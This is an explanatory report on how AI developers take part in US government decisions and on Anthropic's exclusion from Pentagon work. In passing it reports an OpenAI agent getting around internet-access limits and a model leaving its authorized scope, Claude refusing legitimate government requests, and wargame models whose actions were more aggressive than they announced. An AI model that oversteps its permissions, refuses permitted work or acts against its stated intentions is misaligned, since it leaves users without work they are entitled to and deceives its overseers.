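# Whether government AI policy should include developers with differing safety and values positions

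## How AI companies take part in government decisions

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI (now owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX), train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The US government buys these models for its staff, including soldiers, tests them for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and decides what rules the developers must follow. For much of this work, it depends on the developers, who know the models best and control access to them.

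AI developers differ in their safety positions and their values positions. A safety position is what a developer says and does about severe risks from its models, including when it would delay a release. A values position covers what a model should refuse or stay neutral on, and which uses the company will not sell it for. *Trump hosts tech executives as administration doubles down on AI* (Huo, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced systems, while Nvidia and Meta had argued against excessive regulation and did not support a slowdown. This was despite President Trump speaking of "a lot of commonality in the room" when he hosted the heads of the largest AI firms on 29 September 2026. Anthropic had also disagreed with the White House over regulation and how far a company may restrict the use of its products.

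Seeking out developers that disagree with the government and with each other when making AI policy has drawbacks. A supplier that objects to a military use may be little help to an army that wants it, and every company involved has a financial interest in the rules. But if a government doesn't seek out such developers, its officials hear mostly from firms that already share their view. Whether it should is also hard to answer as a single question, because companies take part in very different ways. For example, Anthropic works with government testers and signed a White House pledge, but the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) bars it from defence work.

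### Six roles

AI companies take part most plainly as suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil, an internal portal meant for more than 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal. Suppliers provide a working tool and engineers who understand it, in return for revenue and some say in how the military uses the product. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, drew on more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The records cover contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".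 Biddle interprets them as showing that the Pentagon expects the firms themselves to influence how the armed forces use the technology. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so this interpretation rests on what the government released. It is still plausible, because an engineer who decides which options a planning tool lists first affects decisions, even if that work is not usually called policy.

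Company leaders can also influence what the president reads before he decides, by serving on official advisory boards. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named the first members of PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, in March. They include Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists, lists 13 members with their affiliations, and only one comes from a university. AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* points out that the order that set up the council asks for "diverse perspectives and expertise". Members can frame the problem as they give the government expert advice. PCAST cannot make rules, but its framing may soon matter a good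 deal, since the White House says that Trump has commissioned it to write a report on AI risks.

Commenting on proposed rules gives AI companies limited reach but a firm legal footing. A federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule normally has to publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant ones. If it ignores a serious objection, a court may throw the rule out. The agency also learns from the people who would have to comply where its draft would fail in practice. Much current US policy on advanced models rests on executive orders and voluntary agreements, which don't require a comment period, so developers also write to officials and make their case to state governments. On 20 October OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support requiring "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon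 Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies that partner with the government on model testing let its scientists examine their models, often before public release. The testers work at a small Commerce Department centre that was recently renamed from CAISI to CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence). In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the centre has also renegotiated its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

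Under the May agreements, developers may give the government versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. The government could not easily obtain these versions otherwise, and they let testers see what a model can do once someone has removed its protections.

The developer has influence because it can say no and because the government's side is weak. The US centre for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House now has an informal channel to the centre. Some critics fear that its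 findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others expect the closeness to bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because neither the framework nor the results are public, outsiders cannot tell whether a test was demanding or whether a bad result changed anything.

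Some companies take part as signatories, publicly agreeing to voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed a one-page White House accord on internal checks and outside audits, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. An administration gets a promise this way within days, while a statute could take years. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which means they help write the standards that others will hold them to.

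AI companies can also act as lobbyists or donors. Lobbyists give officials information and ask them or legislators for something directly. OpenAI did this when, by the Associated Press' account, it urged policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. US law bars corporations from giving money directly to federal candidates, so political money tends to come from executives, employee committees and independent groups. Lobbying and donations raise the most obvious worry about regulatory capture, in which public decisions come to serve the regulated industry, or one firm in it, instead of the public. Capture can be difficult to identify, as with OpenAI's request. The company asked for a stronger examiner of its own models, which looks like the opposite of capture, but a large firm can also gain from tests that smaller rivals would struggle to pass.

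### Five ways to be absent

People say that a company has been "shut out" of government when quite different things have happened to it.

A developer may decline to take part even when nobody has excluded it. In June 2018, after protests from its employees, Google said it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme.

A company may also be left out because nobody invites it. The first PCAST list included neither Musk nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). A president has wide freedom in choosing advisers, and no company has a right to a seat.

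An AI company can lose a competition for a government contract when the agency compares the bids against its published criteria and picks another firm. The loser can protest that the agency misapplied those criteria, but a distinctive outlook on AI safety is not in itself a ground for winning.

A formal bar is more serious because it excludes a company however good its bid is. In the Anthropic case, the bar is a supply-chain-risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national-security systems. The designation keeps the supplier out of covered contracts and subcontracts.

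Finally, the government may punish a developer for its views. Unlike the rest, punishment is defined by its motive. An official could punish a developer through a formal bar, a rigged competition or a quietly withdrawn invitation, but each of these could also happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's views. Anyone alleging punishment therefore has to show why the government acted, which is much harder than showing that it acted.

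Here, "exclusion" means a government act that keeps a developer out of a role for which it would otherwise be eligible. A formal bar always counts as exclusion. A developer that declines a role has not been excluded, and one that is not chosen has been excluded only if something illegitimate influenced the choice.

Different complaints about exclusion from government are easy to confuse. Altman had no seat on the council in March, but about five weeks later the Pentagon included OpenAI among eight companies cleared to deploy their technology on its classified networks. His absence from the council was therefore not evidence that OpenAI was barred from contracts. Anthropic's case calls for the same caution, because everyone accepts that the company is barred but the parties dispute why. Anthropic calls the bar retaliation for its public statements on AI safety. The Pentagon says that the company's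 restrictions could compromise military operations, and a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in September, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that relays Reuters.

### How a developer limits what its customers do

The restrictions in that dispute began as a usage policy, which states what customers may not do with a model. Ordinary customers accept the policy when they sign up, and the developer can suspend their accounts if it finds that they broke it. Some prohibitions are red lines, which the developer will not lift for any customer, including the government.

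A customer as large as the Pentagon negotiates its terms, and it prefers a clause that permits any lawful use of the model, with no further limits from the developer. Vincent reports that Anthropic's leadership insisted on contractual guardrails against mass surveillance of Americans and against use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access for what its leaders deem "lawful purposes". The disagreement kept Anthropic's model, Claude, off GenAI.mil.

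Developers can use contracts to limit how the government uses their AI. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and "high-stakes automated decisions", Broadband Breakfast reports. Yet the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the announcement of the eight deals in May, describes all of them, including OpenAI's, as being for "lawful operational use". Both descriptions could be accurate. If the exclusions only repeat what the law already forbids, they add no restrictions on the Pentagon. If they go further, OpenAI has obtained something close to what Anthropic asked for. How much the exclusions restrict the Pentagon depends on their wording and on whether OpenAI could notice a breach, since a developer may see very little of what happens on a classified network.

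A developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests by showing it many examples and rewarding it for turning them down. The model then tends to refuse such requests wherever it runs, and nobody has to monitor the customer. But the model cannot tell from the text of a request whether the user is authorized to make it, so it may refuse an army doctor asking about nerve agents as well as a would-be poisoner. Determined users can also sometimes persuade it to answer. And it may refuse requests that the buyer's contract allows, a problem the Pentagon evidently recognized. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

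Developers' remaining source of leverage is their control of updates, and its strength depends on who runs the computers. When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can replace it, tighten its filters or switch it off without asking the customer. Anthropic used this kind of control in June 2026, when the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models and it complied by blocking everyone's, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*. A customer that runs a copy inside its own sealed network is much less exposed, because the copy keeps working whatever the developer thinks of its use. The developer can only withhold the next version, which is still a real threat because models go out of date quickly, but it takes longer to have an effect.

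### Who holds which role

Four of the six roles produce a contract, an appointment or a signature that identifies the developer holding the role. Any company can comment or lobby without permission, so doing either is weak evidence that the government has chosen to include it.

Only Google holds all four. Meta has a seat on the council, but in June it was the only major developer that had not agreed to submit its models for testing. A spokesperson said then that the company hoped to sign soon. Anthropic, by contrast, has had a testing agreement since 2024 but has been losing its place in defence work. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers.

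The table gives the position in late November 2026. Its supplier column covers the Pentagon only, and its PCAST column the appointments of March.

| Developer | Supplier to the Pentagon | Seat on PCAST | Testing agreement | Signed the White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes: GenAI.mil and classified networks | No | Yes, since August 2024 | Yes |
| Google | Yes: GenAI.mil and classified networks | Yes: Sergey Brin | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |
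| Anthropic | No: designated a supply-chain risk; asked for a rehearing on 13 October | No | Yes, since August 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Not on GenAI.mil's August list or among the eight companies of May | Yes: Mark Zuckerberg | Not as of June 2026 | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes: GenAI.mil and classified networks | No | Yes, since May 2026 | Yes |

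## How developers' safety and values positions differ

Developers differ in their positions on safety and values, which is why it matters which of them hold these roles. The differences are less clear-cut than the companies' reputations suggest, and some companies have changed position within the past year.

### What counts as a position

A developer's safety position on severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, consists of the danger levels at which the developer promises to act, the safeguards it then applies, and its record of delaying or restricting models. The developer's values position can lead to similar restrictions for different reasons.

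Most safety objections to releasing a model would disappear if it never made mistakes and no criminal could steal or misuse it. An objection to using it to watch an entire population would remain, because that objection is about values. Some refusals can rest on either ground. A company might keep its models out of autonomous weapons because they make errors, or because it believes that a person should decide whom to kill. Only the first reason weakens as models improve, so a government negotiating with the company needs to know which reason the company has.

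A policy preference is a view about what the government should require of everyone. Companies have policy preferences about whether states may pass their own AI laws, whether the US should restrict exports of advanced chips, and whether developers may publish models for anyone to download and run. Two companies can agree about how dangerous a model is and still disagree about all of these. Companies' preferences also change. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, but in an October 2026 letter to the state's governor, it supported annual independent audits.

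Commercial interest is harder to separate out, because a company can usually give a principled reason for a rule that also earns it money. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic would continue to downgrade some requests to Claude. One reason was that its terms forbid customers to build competing AI systems with the model, which Anthropic called a standard restriction in the industry. It also cited national security, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. The first reason is about protecting Anthropic's business, while the second is close to a policy preference for export controls, so an official who heard only the second would misjudge the restriction.

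A company's sacrifices for a position are better evidence of its commitment than its description of the position. A refusal that loses a contract or a delay that loses revenue is hard to dismiss as marketing, although the company may still expect the sacrifice to attract staff and customers who admire it.

### When to hold a model back

Anthropic's reputation for caution owes much to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first published in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reported that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense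 to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic sets out its argument more fully in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. It argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore now keeps two lists: measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do, and measures it thinks the whole industry should take, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

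The two lists differ most for the most dangerous capabilities. One threshold in the policy is a model that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. At that point, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably trick it into helping. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to share policy recommendations with officials. It also commits to following the stricter list when it can be confident that competitors are doing the same.

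This reasoning is sound for a single company but troubling when every company adopts it, because each can then wait for the others to act. Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now trust no laboratory's safety promises. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Weaker company commitments could therefore lead to weaker laws where legislators copy what companies already promise.

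A harsher criticism is that Anthropic was never as distinctive as it seemed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that the company always focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm from the chatbots people already use. Cybersecurity researchers have reported misuse of Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to create malware. These reports alone cannot show that Anthropic is laxer than its rivals, because that would require comparing how often criminals succeed with each company's models. Khlaaf's point about priorities is stronger, and it is relevant to who advises the government, because several developers could disagree about catastrophic risk and still all fail to raise ordinary errors.

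OpenAI's recent record also complicates the comparison. In September 2026 it paused training of its most capable models after one of its agents got around limits on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Holding back a finished model is expensive, so these decisions are good evidence that OpenAI will delay for safety. But they followed a series of incidents, so they provide little evidence about whether the company would stop before something went wrong.

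Later that month, the leaders' public statements drew closer together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow development of the most advanced systems, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* also reports that Altman and other leaders supported a measured pace. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg did not think an industry-wide slowdown was necessary, but he cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He therefore disagreed with the others about whether companies should slow down together, though all of them accept that a company may sometimes have to hold back its own model.

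### What to refuse, and what to regulate

Anthropic loosened its safety policy in the same week that it clashed with the Pentagon over limits on military use (CP24, 2026). It gave way to competitive pressure over when to pause development but resisted government pressure over what to sell. Ranking developers on a single scale from cautious to permissive would obscure this difference, because a company can change its position on safety without changing its position on values.

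Anthropic's two red lines on military use concern mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, and OpenAI says it has contractual exclusions on similar subjects. Google dropped its pledge against building AI for weapons in February 2025. Google and xAI have both accepted Pentagon agreements for "lawful operational use". Meta has allowed US defence agencies to use its downloadable Llama models since November 2024. All five companies accept some military use, but they differ in which limits they will put in writing and defend even when doing so hurts them.

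Developers' stated positions on political neutrality are even closer, though developers who share the aim of an unbiased model can still disagree sharply about which bias needs correcting. OpenAI instructs its models to take an objective point of view by default. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested political questions and generally keep its opinions to itself. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it complained that leading models had leaned left and promised that its own would set out both sides. Musk promotes xAI's Grok as truth-seeking, and in July 2025 the company told the model not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, and xAI removed the instruction.

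Developers disagree more openly about regulation. Anthropic recommends in its policy that third parties oversee all relevant frontier developers, decide which must argue that their systems are safe, and judge those arguments. OpenAI has asked for independent audits and a better-funded government testing centre, while Meta has argued against excessive regulation. According to Semafor, Hassabis and Amodei have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Musk supported the 2024 California bill that OpenAI opposed. A government that consulted only Meta, or only Anthropic, would have a poor idea of what regulation the industry could accept.

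### Whether the models themselves behave differently

Developers' statements would matter less to a government if their models all gave much the same advice. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested whether they do by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulated crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once.

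Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender through conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side that had made the move. Only some scenarios had a deadline.

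The win columns below exclude games a model played against itself. The other columns give the share of a model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both times by simulated accident |
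| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the setting. Without a deadline, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won most of the time. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, but in the middle of the range, where nuclear use begins, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than its announcements. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. None of the three models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

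Anthropic went furthest in refusing to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, with lethal autonomous weapons, yet Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in more games than either rival. These facts are consistent because a usage policy governs customers, while a simulation measures what a model does when told to play a leader under threat. But a buyer who chose Claude expecting it to counsel restraint because Anthropic does would have been wrong in these games.

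The game's scoring rewarded escalation, which explains part of the violence. A side gained territory in proportion to how far its action exceeded its opponent's on the escalation scale, and a big enough lead won the game outright. One leader's profile also described him as unpredictable and dramatic. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its habits in either role. That is a fair reply about the differences between models, but it is weaker evidence that the overall level of nuclear use would carry over to a real advisory task.

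Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical confidence, and that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. The models also came from different generations and price ranges. GPT-5.2 was a flagship when Payne tested it, Gemini 3 Flash was a cheaper and faster model, and Claude Sonnet 4 was several months older than both. Some apparent differences between companies may therefore be differences between products.

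Earlier work makes the pattern somewhat more credible. Payne and a colleague tested models on nearly 32,000 decisions in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by betraying a partner who cooperates. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Claude adapted. Those were older versions, so the resemblance suggests that some tendencies persist across releases. Payne suspects that OpenAI's models learned to avoid escalation from training in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless, though he concedes that nobody outside the company can prove it.

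Political neutrality is easier to test because the questions can come in matched pairs. In November 2025, Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of prompts, each requesting the same help from opposite political sides, and had Claude grade whether the two answers were equally helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic both designed the test and used its own model as the grader, although two rival models scored higher than Claude. The method also cannot detect a model that gives both sides equally poor answers. Still, most of the models scored within a few points of each other, a much smaller spread than Payne found in his crises.

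### Buying models by their values

The US government already chooses AI suppliers partly by their models' values. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only large language models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

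That last exception makes the order less strict than its title suggests. A developer can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results. A model that favors certain views may therefore qualify if the buyer knows that it does.

One argument for the order is that the government is a customer, and a customer may specify what it wants. Officials will use these models to answer the public and draft documents. The order applies only to federal purchases and says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also cites real failures, including a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures. That description matches Google's Gemini, and Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people in February 2024. An agency that asked for a historical illustration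 and got that result would have a defective product, whatever the agency's politics.

The objection is that neutrality is contested and the order takes a side in defining it. The order counts "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Researchers argue over both, and an official studying racial gaps in mortgage lending may need a model that can discuss them. Leaving them out would favour one side of that debate, just as insisting on them would. Trump did not present the order as politically neutral either. When he signed it, he condemned "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). Brookings contrasts the order with President Biden's, which stressed protection against unlawful discrimination in the government's own use of AI. A supplier could therefore face nearly opposite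 demands after an election even if its model had not changed.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out presidential policy, was responsible for putting the principles into practice. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It requires agencies to request the developer's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training and known risks, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of tests with paired political prompts. They should treat the requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation.

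The guidance exempts national security systems, though OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic has a different legal basis. Agencies adopted the rules quickly for other systems, and in May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff that agencies must enforce both principles when buying language models. Hickok (2026) objects that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. If she is right, the rules could burden honest vendors with paperwork and still miss a biased model.

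The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, went further at first. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) observed that the GSA's draft contract clause of March 2026 required suppliers to accept any "lawful Government purpose", one of the conditions that Anthropic had rejected from the Pentagon. The draft would also have stopped contractors from refusing to produce an answer because of their own discretionary policies, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). The clause would have overridden every supplier's values positions, including non-political ones, whereas a neutrality rule screens out some.

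GSA softened its AI contract clause after two rounds of comments. The June draft dropped the licence for any lawful purpose but still required contractors to follow the "unbiased AI principles" (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause, issued on 28 September and in force since 19 October, replaces most of that language with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

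Critics welcomed the revisions to GSA's AI acquisitions clause but still had concerns about what remained. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the revisions reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared that officials could apply the label to whatever they disliked and then refuse to work with the company. Her worry is well founded, because an agency can check a model's dates and figures against a reference that a vendor would also accept, but there is no such reference for ideology, so the outcome depends on who judges.

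## How Anthropic was excluded from US defence work

Anthropic was an established defence supplier before the Pentagon excluded it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to Judge Rita Lin's preliminary injunction ruling in one of the two lawsuits Anthropic later brought. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed their agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

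Claude had also been deployed on the military's classified networks. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) says it was "reportedly" the only frontier model on them as of March 2026. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic says the Pentagon’s supply chain risk label*, says only that it was the first.

The fullest public account of Anthropic's exclusion is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Lin issued on 27 August. Much of it rests on statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government could contest them, and Lin treats the facts as undisputed except where she notes otherwise. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that her March ruling contained "dozens of factual errors", according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran's missile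 cities*.

### The earlier political quarrel

Anthropic and the Trump administration were at odds well before they argued about weapons. In January 2025 Amodei opposed Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. That spring the company lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. Amodei called the bill "far too blunt an instrument" in the *New York Times*. Semafor reported in May 2025 that Trump officials had rebuked Anthropic for hiring people from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI safety institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council.

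In the autumn, Amodei criticised Trump's approach to restricting exports of advanced chips, and Anthropic's limits on surveillance caused friction over work for the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration service. In October Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of pursuing regulatory capture. Amodei published a rebuttal, and in December he met administration officials and senators to try to repair relations.

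### The demand for any lawful use

The military dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (the use of weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement). On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services, so accepting Anthropic's restrictions would now have required an exception to a department-wide rule.

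Amodei explained the two red lines to Michael in a series of emails. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would offer little protection where the law has a gap. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable model might not have ended the disagreement.

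The Pentagon objected that a supplier would be limiting what commanders could lawfully do. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him on 4 December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. In a later memo he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both sides may be describing the same offer. To Anthropic, allowing exceptions by telephone was a concession because the alternative was a flat ban, but an officer in the middle of an operation would have had to wait for the company's permission.

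An actual operation made the Pentagon more worried. Michael says that an Anthropic executive, speaking to a software vendor, questioned the use of Claude in an operation overseas. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record before Lin does not show whether the executive was concerned about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. His assurance covered only that operation, so the Pentagon could still doubt how the company would react to the next one.

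Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. By that account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the military and the second that the military needs it.

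On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the request. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### The orders of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump used a post on Truth Social, his social media platform, to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity"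 with Anthropic.

The formal justification came afterwards. Michael signed off a four-page memo on 2 March, Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. Because Hegseth used two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The memo warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. It said this risk had grown because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond those set by law and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

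Anthropic answered the claim about disabling Claude with evidence that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it running. The government did not rebut this evidence. But Anthropic does shape a model's refusals during training, before it hands the model over. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeals record describes Claude refusing government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble with the ordinary commercial version in 2025, and Anthropic says it worked promptly to fix the problem.

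This leaves the Pentagon with a narrower but real worry that a new version of Claude might refuse a task the old one performed. The Pentagon tests each version before approving it, and those tests should catch common refusals. Refusals that appear only in unusual situations would be harder to find, but this is true of any developer's model.

The two sides were still exchanging contract language while this happened. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Amodei said publicly on 5 March that the recent conversations had been productive. Michael replied on X that there was no active negotiation.

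### Whether politics explains the exclusion

Amodei initially told staff, in a memo on 27 February, that the administration disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. He apologised for the memo's contents after it leaked. A senior Pentagon official told CNN that "from the very beginning" the dispute had been about one principle, the military's freedom to use technology for all lawful purposes.

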